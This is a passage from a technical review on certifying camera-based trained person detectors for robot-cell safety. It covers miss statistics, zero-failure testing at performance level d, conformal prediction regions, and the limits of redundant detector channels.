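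None of the robot tests above gives a separate miss rate for crouching workers, unusual clothing or glare. *Prévention des collisions engins — piétons*, an INRS article by Tihay, Lamy and colleagues on vehicles and pedestrians, calls for a precise account of when a detection system fails to detect people and of the tests needed to confirm its performance. The article applies this to established sensors too, since a laser scanner may miss someone dressed in black.

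Several of these causes stem from the training data. Taiwo and Ekechi's detector and three of Bricher and Müller's four models learned from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, few of which show a person in a welding mask from above. The public data from robot cells are narrow. One set, in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), has three camera positions and never more than one person in an image, so it can't show whether a detector finds a worker standing behind a colleague. *LiHRA* (2025) addresses a lack of good data on realistic work with robots, including dangerous events. It adds lidar recordings of six kinds of shared work, each in a safe and a hazardous version.

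### Why a score per image misleads

Suppose the camera in the example cell takes 30 images a second for 200 seconds, or 6,000 images. The worker is in the monitored space for 20 of those seconds. Three detectors each get 60 of the 6,000 images wrong.

| The 60 errors | Accuracy per image | Recall | Longest time the worker goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms while the cell is empty | 99% | 100% | 0 s |
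| Missed detections, one image at a time | 99% | 90% | 0.03 s |
| Missed detections, all in a row | 99% | 90% | 2 s |

The false alarms reduce the factory's output. If the detector misses a worker in one image, the worker can walk about 5 cm farther before the robot reacts. If it misses them for two seconds, they can walk 3.2 m, which is more than the 2.31 m separation distance, so they could reach the arm before it starts to brake.

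Accuracy is the same in all three cases because it counts a false alarm and a missed detection equally. It also depends on how long the cell is empty. If the maker recorded the empty cell for another hour and the detector made no errors in that time, accuracy would rise to 99.95%, but the worker would still go undetected for two seconds. Recall leaves out the empty images, but it is the same whether the misses are scattered or consecutive.

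Misses tend to come in a row, because a box that hides a worker in one image usually hides them in the next, and a crouching worker stays crouched for a while. This makes long runs of misses more likely than if each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, in which case 60 in a row would practically never happen. Tracking software, such as Amaya-Mejía and colleagues', can bridge short gaps by predicting where a person has gone, but it can't help with a worker the detector hasn't found yet.

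A miss rate of zero can be misleading, because the system may still stop the robot unnecessarily. In an earlier laboratory study with one participant, Taiwo and Ekechi recorded no missed dangers, but 65% of the images showed an unnecessary stop. They have since traced this result largely to the stopping rule, which measured only the sideways distance between person and robot. The robot therefore stopped for anyone in a long strip in front of or behind it, however far away they were. When they applied the same rule and 0.5 m limit to pedestrians' true positions, it again missed nobody, but at most a fifth of the stops were necessary.

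Taiwo and Ekechi recommend counting whole dangerous encounters as well as single images. In their first scene, the robot never stopped in 45% of the encounters. They also calculated their margins of error from ten-second blocks of video, because neighbouring images are too similar to count as separate evidence.

For the example cell, the natural unit to score is one approach by the worker. The detector succeeds if it reports the worker within 0.1 s of their entering the zone and never loses them for more than 0.1 s before they leave. Otherwise it fails that approach, no matter how many images it got right.

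## Can testing show that missed detections are rare enough?

Testing in a single cell would take centuries to show that the camera misses approaching workers rarely enough for performance level d (PL d). A maker can instead test less and fill the gap with calculation and simulation. A research system from 2026 reached the PL d band this way, but under assumptions that the example cell doesn't meet.

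The standards set no separate limit for missed detections. The natural target is the upper limit of the PL d band, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, although the calculated PFHD formally covers only hardware faults. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it serves, even though IEC 61508 requires makers to follow development methods but not to demonstrate that reliability. Their argument is a reason to hold the detector to the PL d limit.

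### Three million hours without a miss

Suppose a camera dangerously misses a worker λ times an hour on average, and the misses are independent of each other. The chance of no misses in T hours is then e^(−λT). For a camera at the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this chance falls to 5% after 3 million hours. A maker who observes that many hours without a miss can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the limit, but collecting those hours in one cell running day and night would take about 340 years.

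Dividing the hourly limit on dangerous misses by the number of approaches per hour gives the maker a limit per approach. In a cell with ten approaches an hour, the chance of a dangerous miss must be below 10⁻⁷ per approach. The example cell has thirty an hour, so its limit is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
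| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours | 4.6 million hours |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per approach (ten an hour) | 30 million approaches | 46 million approaches |
| Below 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per approach (thirty an hour) | 90 million approaches | 138 million approaches |

Staging the approaches saves time because testers don't have to wait for a worker to return. Even if actors walked into the zone every ten seconds around the clock, 30 million approaches would take nine and a half years, and 90 million would take more than 28 years. The controller and brakes also account for part of the allowed failure rate. In the earlier example, the camera may contribute at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, which lengthens the test to 5.4 million hours.

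A good camera could still fail such a test. A camera whose true miss rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of running for 3 million hours without a miss, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. After a miss, the maker can't just extend the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which applies the same formula to road tests of automated cars, explains that doing so would raise the chance of passing a bad system above the stated 5%. The maker may have to change the system and start again.

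The maker must also set the detector's confidence threshold before the test. Suppose the camera misses two workers, and the maker finds that a slightly lower threshold would have detected both. The recordings don't count as a failure-free test at the lower threshold, because the maker chose that threshold to fit those recordings. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), this kind of choice can make a system look more reliable than it is.

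### What a thousand cells would prove

A thousand cells could collect 3 million hours in about four months. During that time the camera would have to run as an assistance system, with a light barrier protecting the workers. The barrier would also record every entry, so the maker could check whether the camera had reported it. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions for the calculation include perfect failure detection. Without the barrier, if the camera missed a worker and the arm happened not to hit them, the records would not show the failure.

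The other conditions are harder to meet. The approaches must be independent, but one worker carrying the same box to the same turntable 240 times a shift provides much less evidence than 240 different people would. The software must also retain nothing from one trial to the next. A fixed detector meets this condition, and tracking software can too if it resets whenever the cell is empty and the maker counts each approach as one trial.

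Finally, future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. Years of records without that combination would not show how reliable the program would be at a new site where it occurs every few weeks. A particular combination of clothing, posture and light could likewise change how a trained detector behaves, even though it has no such switch.

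Averaging over many sites can hide a bad one. Suppose that in one of the thousand cells the camera misses workers at 100 times the permitted rate, perhaps because of low sun. That cell would average 0.3 dangerous misses in its 3,000 hours, so it would have a 74% chance of recording none. The whole fleet could pass while the workers in that cell had far less protection than PL d requires.

### Ways to need less evidence

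In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of life-critical software because the tests would take too long. Models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate didn't solve this problem. Later researchers have looked for other evidence that a maker could combine with test hours.

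One approach is to measure how often the detector misses in a single image and use that to calculate the chance that it misses the worker entirely. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a camera that detects airport signs. It sets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation and relates that to the chance of a miss in each image. In the example cell, the detector has three images in which to report the worker. If misses in successive images were independent, a miss rate of 0.32% per image would be low enough, since the chance of missing the worker in all three would be 0.0032³, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. About a thousand images without a miss would support that per-image rate. But misses tend to occur in consecutive images, so the calculation can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

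Earlier evidence can also shorten the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) finds that a conservative form of Bayesian inference, which combines earlier evidence with test results, can substantially reduce the failure-free driving needed. The reduction is justified only if the earlier evidence is sound. For a camera, that evidence would have to come from sources such as the test results for each listed condition, and the list may be incomplete.

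*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) has a more practical answer, taken from aviation. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights in its lifetime, but might have only about a thousand test flights before certification. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. Experience from those months can then support the next six with a larger fleet.

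A camera maker could start with ten cells and expand in the same way. This is probably the best response to the 340-year figure, but it works less well for a detector than for an aircraft. The argument starts from a reasonable chance, established by other means, that the software has no faults, whereas a detector will certainly miss some people in some conditions. The workers in the first ten cells also need full protection from the first day, so a light barrier would have to stay in place until there was enough evidence.

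### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to measure how large the detector's errors are so that the robot can allow for them, rather than trying to prove that the detector is nearly perfect. Conformal prediction is one way to do this.

Suppose a model predicts where a worker's wrist will be. The maker takes 999 recorded cases that were not used in training, measures how far each prediction was from the true position, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 12 cm, the maker draws a sphere with a radius of 12 cm around every future prediction. The next wrist will then be inside its sphere with a probability of at least 99%.

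If the new case is of the same kind as the 999 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of those places it is no larger than the 990th recorded error. The calculation needs no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed, so it holds even for a poor model, although the spheres will be larger.

The conformal method requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the method is not necessarily robust when conditions change, even though people often call it distribution-free.

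The 99% is also an average over all cases. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives it as the standard guarantee. If one case in a hundred involves a crouching worker, the spheres could fail for every crouching worker and still reach 99%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives a similar warning about subgroups. Rare routes are also a problem. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a region built from samples may cover most outcomes but miss an unlikely group elsewhere, such as the few occasions when a worker walks round the back of the turntable.

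Guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes a lot of data. A 99.99% region needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, and one that fails once in 100 million cases needs about 100 million. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, consider this a basic obstacle for robots near people. They argue that such robots need failure probabilities below 10⁻⁸, but none of the methods they surveyed went below 0.001. A robot with a 0.001 chance of a violation in every ten seconds will have one about every three hours on average.

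Cheng and colleagues tested several models of driver behaviour on recordings of German motorway traffic. They made the task easier for the models in several ways, including by providing training examples close to each test case and telling them in advance which lane each driver was heading for. A bell curve fitted the drivers' behaviour reasonably well down to events with a probability of about 1 in 100, but for rarer events it was often wrong by several orders of magnitude. Methods that assumed no particular curve needed impractical amounts of data. Although factory workers differ from motorway drivers, recordings of them will also contain few examples of rare movements.

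### From camera images to a moving robot

The 2026 system combines conformal prediction with an existing robot controller called SARA shield. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues developed the controller at the Technical University of Munich and describe it in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

In every control cycle, SARA shield plans a short piece of the intended movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates all the space that the arm could sweep and all the space that the person could reach before the arm stops. If the two don't overlap, the arm makes the short movement. If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in an earlier cycle. The arm starts from rest, so it always has a checked way to stop. (The 2024 version can also permit contact that is too weak to injure anyone.)

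This reasoning holds only if the controller's assumptions are true. Thumm and colleagues assume that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, that the arm follows its commands within a known error, and that the error and delay in measuring the person's position never exceed known limits. They measured position with a motion-tracking system. A camera with a trained detector has no guaranteed maximum error, so the developers of the 2026 system replaced the limit on measurement error with conformal regions.

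1. Two cameras photograph the person, and a trained detector locates 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is.
2. Software combines the two views into positions in three dimensions. (In trials with a real robot, a single depth camera did this job.)
3. A second model uses the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, to predict the next ten, which cover 0.4 s.
4. Conformal prediction sets the size of a sphere around each joint at each of the ten moments. The software joins neighbouring spheres and adds the thickness of the body to get the space the person may occupy.
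5. SARA shield checks the planned movement against that space every 4 ms.

A monitor also scores each image for how much it differs from the training data. The developers set its threshold so that it rejects about 10% of ordinary inputs. When the monitor rejects an image, the software replaces the measured pose with the one it predicted earlier. The software accepts a new movement prediction only if the last three poses were measured from images. In the full test, it could accept one about 75% of the time. The developers acknowledge that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the reused predictions.

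The software also treats an image in which it finds nobody as out-of-distribution. This is a sensible response to a missed detection, because it keeps the person's last predicted position in the calculation for a while. But it assumes that exactly one person is always present. In the example cell the worker keeps leaving, so the software would have to distinguish a worker who has left from one the detector has missed, which is the original problem.

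### How the bound reaches PL d

The developers tested the system on Human3.6M, a public collection of laboratory recordings of people doing everyday activities. They estimated two probabilities and multiplied them by the number of checks per hour.

Each prediction has 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at ten moments, and fails if any sphere doesn't contain its joint. The developers put the chance of failure at no more than 1.30 × 10⁻². Two successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so they test almost the same movement. To correct for this overlap, the developers measured how long failures tend to persist and reduced the sample size accordingly. For instance, if the test contained 100,000 predictions and the persistence measure were 50, the correction would leave the equivalent of 1,000 independent predictions.

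Most failed predictions are harmless, since the person may be several metres away or the arm may be moving in another direction. To find out how many are dangerous, the developers replayed them in simulation, placing the person at random positions and orientations around a robot doing a pick-and-place task. In 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements, the arm touched the person four times after the controller had classified its movement as safe. That is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per placement, with an upper limit of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ at the developers' chosen confidence level.

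At one check every 4 ms there are 900,000 an hour, so the bound is:

900,000 × 1.30 × 10⁻² × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour

The overall confidence is 99.999%. A direct test would need 11.5 million failure-free hours to support the same claim with that confidence. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts one bad prediction as about ten failures. This happens because the controller checks 250 times a second, while the software makes at most 25 predictions a second.

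The method of drawing the regions makes an enormous difference to the result.

| How the software draws the regions | Median volume | Simulated contacts | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last measured pose, expanding at 2 m/s as in ISO 13855 | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Predicted movement, with one calibrated factor for all joints and moments | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
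| Predicted movement, calibrated for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Predicted movement, with bell-curve estimates and no calibration | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The third row shows the developers' preferred version. Its regions are 7.6 times smaller than under the ISO 13855 model, which for a sphere means a radius of roughly 28 cm instead of 55 cm, so the arm can keep working with a person considerably closer. The fourth row shows that without calibration, the bound is equivalent to a dangerous failure every 62 hours, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' findings about bell curves.

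### What the figure supports

The bound allows 11,700 failed predictions an hour. It reaches PL d only because almost none of these failures led to contact in the simulation, so the simulation has to be realistic.

All 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements replay the same few hundred failures, since the test produced only 436. Moving a failure to another spot hundreds of millions of times shows precisely how dangerous that failure is, but it can't reveal one that never occurred in the recordings. Suppose a box causes the system to miss the worker completely in one approach in a million, and the arm then hits them. At thirty approaches an hour, this alone would cause 3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, thirty times the limit. Running ten times as many placements, with the same proportion of contacts, would lower the developers' bound to about a third of its present value without adding any evidence about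 people.

The recordings come from very few people. The developers trained the system on five people, calibrated it on half of the recordings of a sixth and tested it on a seventh. The correction for overlap accounts for similarity between movements from one moment to the next, but not for differences between people. The developers also removed test movements faster than 2 m/s, because ISO 13855 assumes that nobody exceeds this speed. These movements are probably among the hardest to predict, and a worker grabbing at a falling part could easily make one.

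In the simulation, a person is always within 10 m of the robot and is in its path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the danger is proportional to the time spent in the path, the bound passes 10⁻⁶ at about 2.4 minutes an hour, which is less than five seconds per approach in the example cell. If a worker spent ten seconds in the arm's path per approach, the bound would rise to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, in the PL c band. Random placement also relies on failures being no more common near the robot than elsewhere, but they may be more common there because the arm can block the camera's view.

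Even if the figure is right, it covers only the prediction. Adding the earlier example's 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller and stopping function brings the total to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is again outside PL d. The developers call their bound necessary but not sufficient for PL d, which also depends on the system's design. Their system is a single channel without redundant hardware, so it can't meet category 3 on its own.

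They also list real-time guarantees as future work. On a powerful PC, the software took a median of 66 ms, but a separation calculation must use the maximum. In their trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. This is encouraging, but a few trials provide little evidence about a rate of one in a million hours.

The system shows how a maker could turn a detector's errors into distances that a robot controller can use, and how to calculate a failure rate from them with every assumption stated. This is a narrower achievement than reaching PL d. An assessor could ask the maker to repeat the calculation with recordings from the actual cell that include more people and realistic positions.

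### A new site, new workwear or a new model

Suppose the maker has done all this for one cell and wants to sell the camera to a second factory, where the camera hangs lower and the workers crouch more often. The old and new cases aren't exchangeable, so the original calibration doesn't guarantee that the regions are large enough in the second factory, although they may be.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) offers the best reply. If the new site has the same kinds of situation in different proportions, the maker can give the old cases different weights. For example, if workers crouched in 1% of the original approaches and crouch in 10% of the new ones, each crouching case needs about ten times its former weight. The maker has to know the new proportions or estimate them from a large number of images, but nobody has to mark the true body positions in them, so a camera could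 collect the images in a few shifts.

Weighting can't make up for missing cases, such as crouching workers when nobody crouched in the original recordings. Even ten examples would be far too few for a 99.99% region. The maker could instead calibrate again at the new site, but at 240 approaches a shift, collecting 9,999 cases would take about 42 shifts and require a second measuring system to record where people really were. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) avoids the second system by using the model's own answers as provisional labels. In tests on small pictures of digits and objects, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The method seems risky for missed detections, because a missed worker's cell would be provisionally labelled empty.

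New workwear can change how well a camera detects people on every approach from the day they start wearing it. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American insurers' institute IIHS, describes night tests of three cars' automatic brakes with a dummy crossing the road. With the dummy in black and the crossing lit to the recommended level, a Mazda CX-5 reduced its speed by 84% on average. With reflective strips on the dummy's arms and legs, neither the Mazda nor a Honda CR-V slowed down at all. A Subaru Forester stopped in almost every trial. Tests by the motoring organisation AAA, reported in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, gave similarly mixed results, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

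These results come from cars on dark roads, whose detection systems differ from factory cameras. But they show that clothing meant to make people more visible can make a detector more likely to miss them, and that the effect depends on the product. An employer should therefore treat new workwear as a change to the safety system and have it tested before anyone wears it in the cell.

A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs might detect the new clothes, but the 2026 system's monitor hasn't been tested on this. In its developers' tests, it did very well at distinguishing their data from pictures of tigers and from movements with the order of the poses scrambled. However, it flagged only 2 of the 436 failed predictions in the main test, so an input can pass the monitor and still lead to an error.

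Some methods adjust the regions while the system is running. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent cases more weight, which limits the loss of coverage when conditions drift. This would suit gradual changes, such as dust building up on a lens, better than sudden ones, such as a switch to new uniforms. For sudden and unknown changes, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes online methods that guarantee coverage only on average over time. They could miss workers for a whole morning after the uniforms change and still meet the guarantee by using oversized regions for the rest of the week. They also need to learn the worker's true position after each prediction, and in a factory the only source may be the same camera whose prediction is being checked.

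Retraining the detector also invalidates the calibration, because the sorted list of errors came from the old parameters. This is the easiest change to deal with, because the maker can run the stored recordings through the new model and sort the new errors without asking anyone to walk up to a robot again. The maker must keep a separate set of recordings for the final test, because if it tries twenty versions on the same recordings and keeps the best, some of that version's advantage will be luck.

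Changing the robot can have the same effect even if the camera is unchanged. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a new control policy may invalidate the guarantee because it changes the data the system encounters. If the factory speeds up the arm, workers may hurry to keep pace or lean back to avoid it. The stored recordings can't show this change in behavior because they were made when the robot was slower.

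## Can a system be certified without relying on the trained detector alone?

A system can be certified without relying on the trained detector alone if the robot still stops when the detector misses someone. The surest way is to have a conventional sensor that already reaches performance level d (PL d) trigger the stop, and to give the detector only tasks that can't remove protection. A cell built this way still stops for carts and driverless vehicles. Designs that avoid those stops give the detector some control over whether the robot stops, so the maker has to show how rarely the detector misses people.

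### When the detector becomes part of the safety function

Suppose a laser scanner guards the example cell and a driverless vehicle passes 2 m from the arm. The scanner can't distinguish a vehicle from a person, so the arm stops. To save time, the integrator lets a trained detector cancel the stop whenever it classifies the object as a vehicle. Later a worker walks up behind a large box, and the detector classifies the box and the worker together as a vehicle. The arm keeps moving because the detector cancels the stop, even though the scanner detected them.

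The scanner's PL d rating doesn't protect this worker, because the arm stops only if the scanner detects an object and the detector doesn't cancel the stop. The detector is therefore part of the safety function and has to meet PL d too. The same rule applies to muting, in which sensors suspend a light curtain while a pallet passes through. ISO 13849-1 treats muting as a safety function, so the muting sensors must also meet the required level.

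The detector also becomes part of the safety function if it can let the arm speed up, shrink the zone or restart the arm after a stop. If it can only slow or stop the arm, its errors reduce output but leave the scanner's protection in place. The integrator still has to show that a crash in the detector's computer can't delay or block the scanner's signal.

| Design | Path from sensor to stop | What carries the safety function | Performance level |
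|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional sensor guards, detector can only slow the arm | Laser scanner → safety controller → brakes | Scanner, controller and brakes | PL d with suitable parts |
| Detector and rule-based method in parallel | Either one → safety controller → brakes | The rule-based method, if the detector can't cancel its stops | That of the rule-based method |
| Two detectors or sensor types vote | Two channels → voting logic → brakes | Both channels and the voting logic | PL d only with evidence that both rarely miss the same person |
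| Detector with a monitor and a fixed zone in reserve | Camera → detector and monitor → safety controller → brakes | Detector and monitor, whenever the fixed zone is off | PL d for the fixed zone, unproven for the rest |

### A conventional sensor guards and the detector slows the arm

Even a detector that can only slow the arm can prevent some stops. In the example cell, the arm needs a stopping zone of 2.31 m at 1.0 m/s, but only 1.8 m at 0.56 m/s. The safety controller can store both zones and choose between them based on the arm's measured speed. When the detector reports a worker 3 m away, the robot's ordinary program slows the arm to 0.56 m/s, and the controller switches to the smaller zone. The worker can then walk past at 2 m without stopping the arm. If the detector misses the worker, the arm stays at full speed, the larger zone stays active, and the scanner stops the arm when the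 worker enters that zone.

The arm still stops for any vehicle that enters the active zone. If a vehicle enters every five minutes and each stop halts production for ten seconds, the cell loses two minutes an hour, or about 3% of its output. A factory can weigh that loss against the cost of proving that a detector is reliable enough to prevent these stops.

More sophisticated robot controllers could bring larger gains, but they depend more on perception. In tests by Parma and colleagues, the controller that strayed from its path completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the planned points on the path. Another controller, which slows the arm and lets it leave its path only within set limits, completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points. The arm completed 41 laps under the conventional speed limit.

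Both new controllers need the person's position, speed and acceleration. They treat the acceleration as constant while the arm brakes, and a margin of 0.25 m must cover any error. In trials with a real arm, software located 18 points on the operator's body using a stereo camera, and a combined radar and camera sensor checked the operator's position. Parma and colleagues didn't measure how often this equipment missed someone. Their controller applies the distance limit to pairs of points, one on the person and one on the robot, so the limit has no effect if the camera finds nobody.

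Parma and colleagues write that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but they also measured moments when the arm was moving towards a person who was already too close. The person had moved faster than the arm could reverse, and the researchers suggest a larger margin for such cases. The software also failed to find a new command in time in 0.0004% of control cycles, and the arm then repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles a second, that happens about seven times an hour. One repeated command lasts only 2 ms, but an assessor would want to know how many could occur in a row.

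An integrator could put a laser scanner underneath such a controller to protect people the camera misses, but would have to set the scanner's zone on the assumption that anyone inside it is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The conventional controller completed only 41 laps because it used the same assumption, so the scanner would probably remove much of the gain.

Some researchers have put safeguards around a trained motion planner instead of a detector. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for Hitachi. The institute trained a planner by trial and error to make a simulated arm carry a workpiece to a target while a worker entered the workspace in different ways. It then added an "AI Safety Envelope" around the planner, a set of measures that protect, monitor and check the system while it runs. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure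 increased the share that ended safely, and combining them all increased it further.

The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost output acceptable, but its project description gives no figures for the loss or the safety rate. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), the conference paper on this work, argues that AI still isn't trustworthy enough for safety-critical uses without such safeguards. An envelope can block a dangerous movement only if it has the worker's position, so a real cell would still need a sensor that reliably finds the worker.

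### Motion detection alongside the detector

PROTECT, the Fraunhofer demonstrator, combines a trained detector for people and driverless vehicles with conventional motion detection, which uses no machine learning. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera may be visible to another. Kurzidem and colleagues intend the motion detection as a fallback for people the trained detector misses because they are partly hidden, in an unusual pose or wearing something like a fire protection suit.

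If either the trained detector or motion detection can stop the arm, and neither can override the other, adding the detector can't make the cell less safe than motion detection alone. The maker could then base the performance level entirely on motion detection, provided it is good enough. It may not be, because a worker who kneels motionless beside the turntable produces no movement to detect. A distance sensor would be better to pair with the detector, since it measures the worker's body whether or not the worker moves.

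But PROTECT is also supposed to keep the arm at full speed when a vehicle passes, which Fraunhofer IKS presents as one of its main advantages over existing protection. Motion detection responds to both vehicles and workers, so the arm can keep its speed only if the detector's classification overrides the motion signal. The software might, for instance, ignore all movement inside the box that the detector draws around a vehicle, but a worker walking close beside the vehicle could be inside the same box. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore make telling people from vehicles part of the safety function.

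An integrator could avoid this by having each vehicle send its position to the safety controller over a safety-rated link. The controller would then ignore only the vehicle's known outline. The maker would have to prove that the vehicle reports its position correctly, which is a more familiar engineering problem than proving that a neural network recognises a vehicle.

Kurzidem and colleagues set a target of PL b for the detector, with fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. On the risk graph, PL b is enough only if any injury would heal, so it wouldn't be enough for a heavy arm. Their detector missed about 25% of the people in their deliberately difficult test images. They calculate the probability of missing the same person in nine images in a row as 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵. They point out that this calculation holds only if the misses are statistically independent,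 which they aren't when someone is hidden behind a box.

The calculation also compares a probability per nine images with a limit per hour. In the example cell, thirty approaches an hour, each with a 4 × 10⁻⁶ chance of a miss, would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses an hour, twelve times the PL b limit. If the person might not be detected until the ninth image, the separation distance also has to cover the time taken by the eight extra images, which adds 0.69 m at 30 images a second.

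PROTECT is still a prototype. At the end of 2025, the researchers presented it to machine builders, sensor makers and people from the German testing organisation TÜV. They were still asking industry and certifiers for feedback in 2026 because they consider the safety of AI components unresolved.

### Two channels and the misses they share

Suppose two channels each miss 1 in 1,000 approaches, and either can stop the arm. If their errors are independent, both miss the same approach about once in a million approaches. But suppose 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that makes both channels miss, such as a failed lamp. These shared misses have a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and coincidental misses add about 10⁻⁶. The pair therefore misses about 1 approach in 20,000, or one every 83 shifts in the example cell.

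Even fully independent channels wouldn't reach PL d at these rates. They would miss one approach in a million, which at thirty approaches an hour is 3 × 10⁻⁵ misses an hour, thirty times the limit. The shared causes of failure raise that to about 1,500 times the limit.

For trained models, 5% may be optimistic. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small neural networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. It was between 0.57 and 0.74. They also derive a simple approximation for two channels with the same failure probability p and correlation ρ:

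probability that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p²

The 5% in the example corresponds to ρ = 0.05. With ρ = 0.6, the pair would miss about 1 approach in 1,700, which is little better than one channel alone. Training the two networks on separate images reduced the correlation most, while giving them different architectures hardly changed it. A special training method could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. The networks were wrong on roughly 9% to 34% of images, so the correlation could be quite different for detectors that miss only 1 in 1,000.

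A maker would have to measure the correlation between its own channels, which takes almost as much data as testing the pair directly. Under Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that the correlation is low enough to meet the example cell's PL d limit would take about 80 million approaches, compared with 90 million for the direct test.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested real object detectors in a driving simulator. One detector was wrong on 19% of objects, counting both misses and false alarms. That detector and a second one with a different architecture were both wrong on the same 9.6% of objects. If the second was about as accurate as the first, independent errors would have made that figure about 4%. Five different detectors were still all wrong on 4.4% of objects.

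No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes, but some combinations shared fewer errors than others. Both detectors were wrong on 7% of objects in the best pair, compared with about 15% in pairs from the YOLO family, a popular series of detectors with similar designs. So architecture mattered more here than in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments.

Nagao and Machida also ran one detector on images from several cameras. With five cameras, the detector got 9.7% of objects wrong in every view, about the same as two different detectors on one camera. But the extra cameras were only 30 to 60 cm from the first, so they had nearly the same view. Cameras on opposite sides of a robot cell should do better when a box or the arm hides the worker.

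### Conditions that defeat both channels

An integrator can find many shared causes before testing, by asking what each condition in the cell does to both channels.

| Condition | Two detectors on the same camera | Overhead camera and laser scanner near the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Both fail | The scanner works because it supplies its own light |
| Large box in front of the worker | Both may miss the worker | The scanner measures the legs or the box |
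| Dirt on the lens | Both fail | The scanner has its own window, though thick dust in the air can affect both |
| Black clothing | Both may miss the worker on a dark floor | The scanner may also miss cloth that reflects little light |

Two different types of sensor share fewer causes of failure than two detectors on one camera, but black clothing can still make both sensors fail. The employer can remove some causes because it controls the lighting and can choose the workwear. Bermuth and colleagues rely on the employer doing this, and on placing cameras so that less of the worker is hidden.

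All this assumes that either channel can stop the arm on its own. If the arm stopped only when both channels detected the worker, two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 approaches would together miss up to 1 in 500.

### What two redundant prototypes achieved

Bermuth and colleagues combined three trained detectors with different architectures and tested them on 1,100 labelled images of ten people sorting returned parcels beside a robot. On their own, two of the detectors missed a few people. The third found everyone, but 11% of its detections didn't match a real person.

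The researchers tried two ways of combining the results. In the first, the robot stops if the detectors' results differ in the number of people or the positions of their joints. This would have stopped it in 21% of the images. The stops would probably cluster in places the cameras see badly, so a worker standing there could keep the robot stationary the whole time. Matching results also don't prove that the area is safe, because all three detectors could miss the same worker.

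In the other combination, the robot avoids every position that any detector reports. It would not have to stop when the detectors disagree, but about 12% of the reported joints were more than half a metre from the real ones, so it would also avoid empty space.

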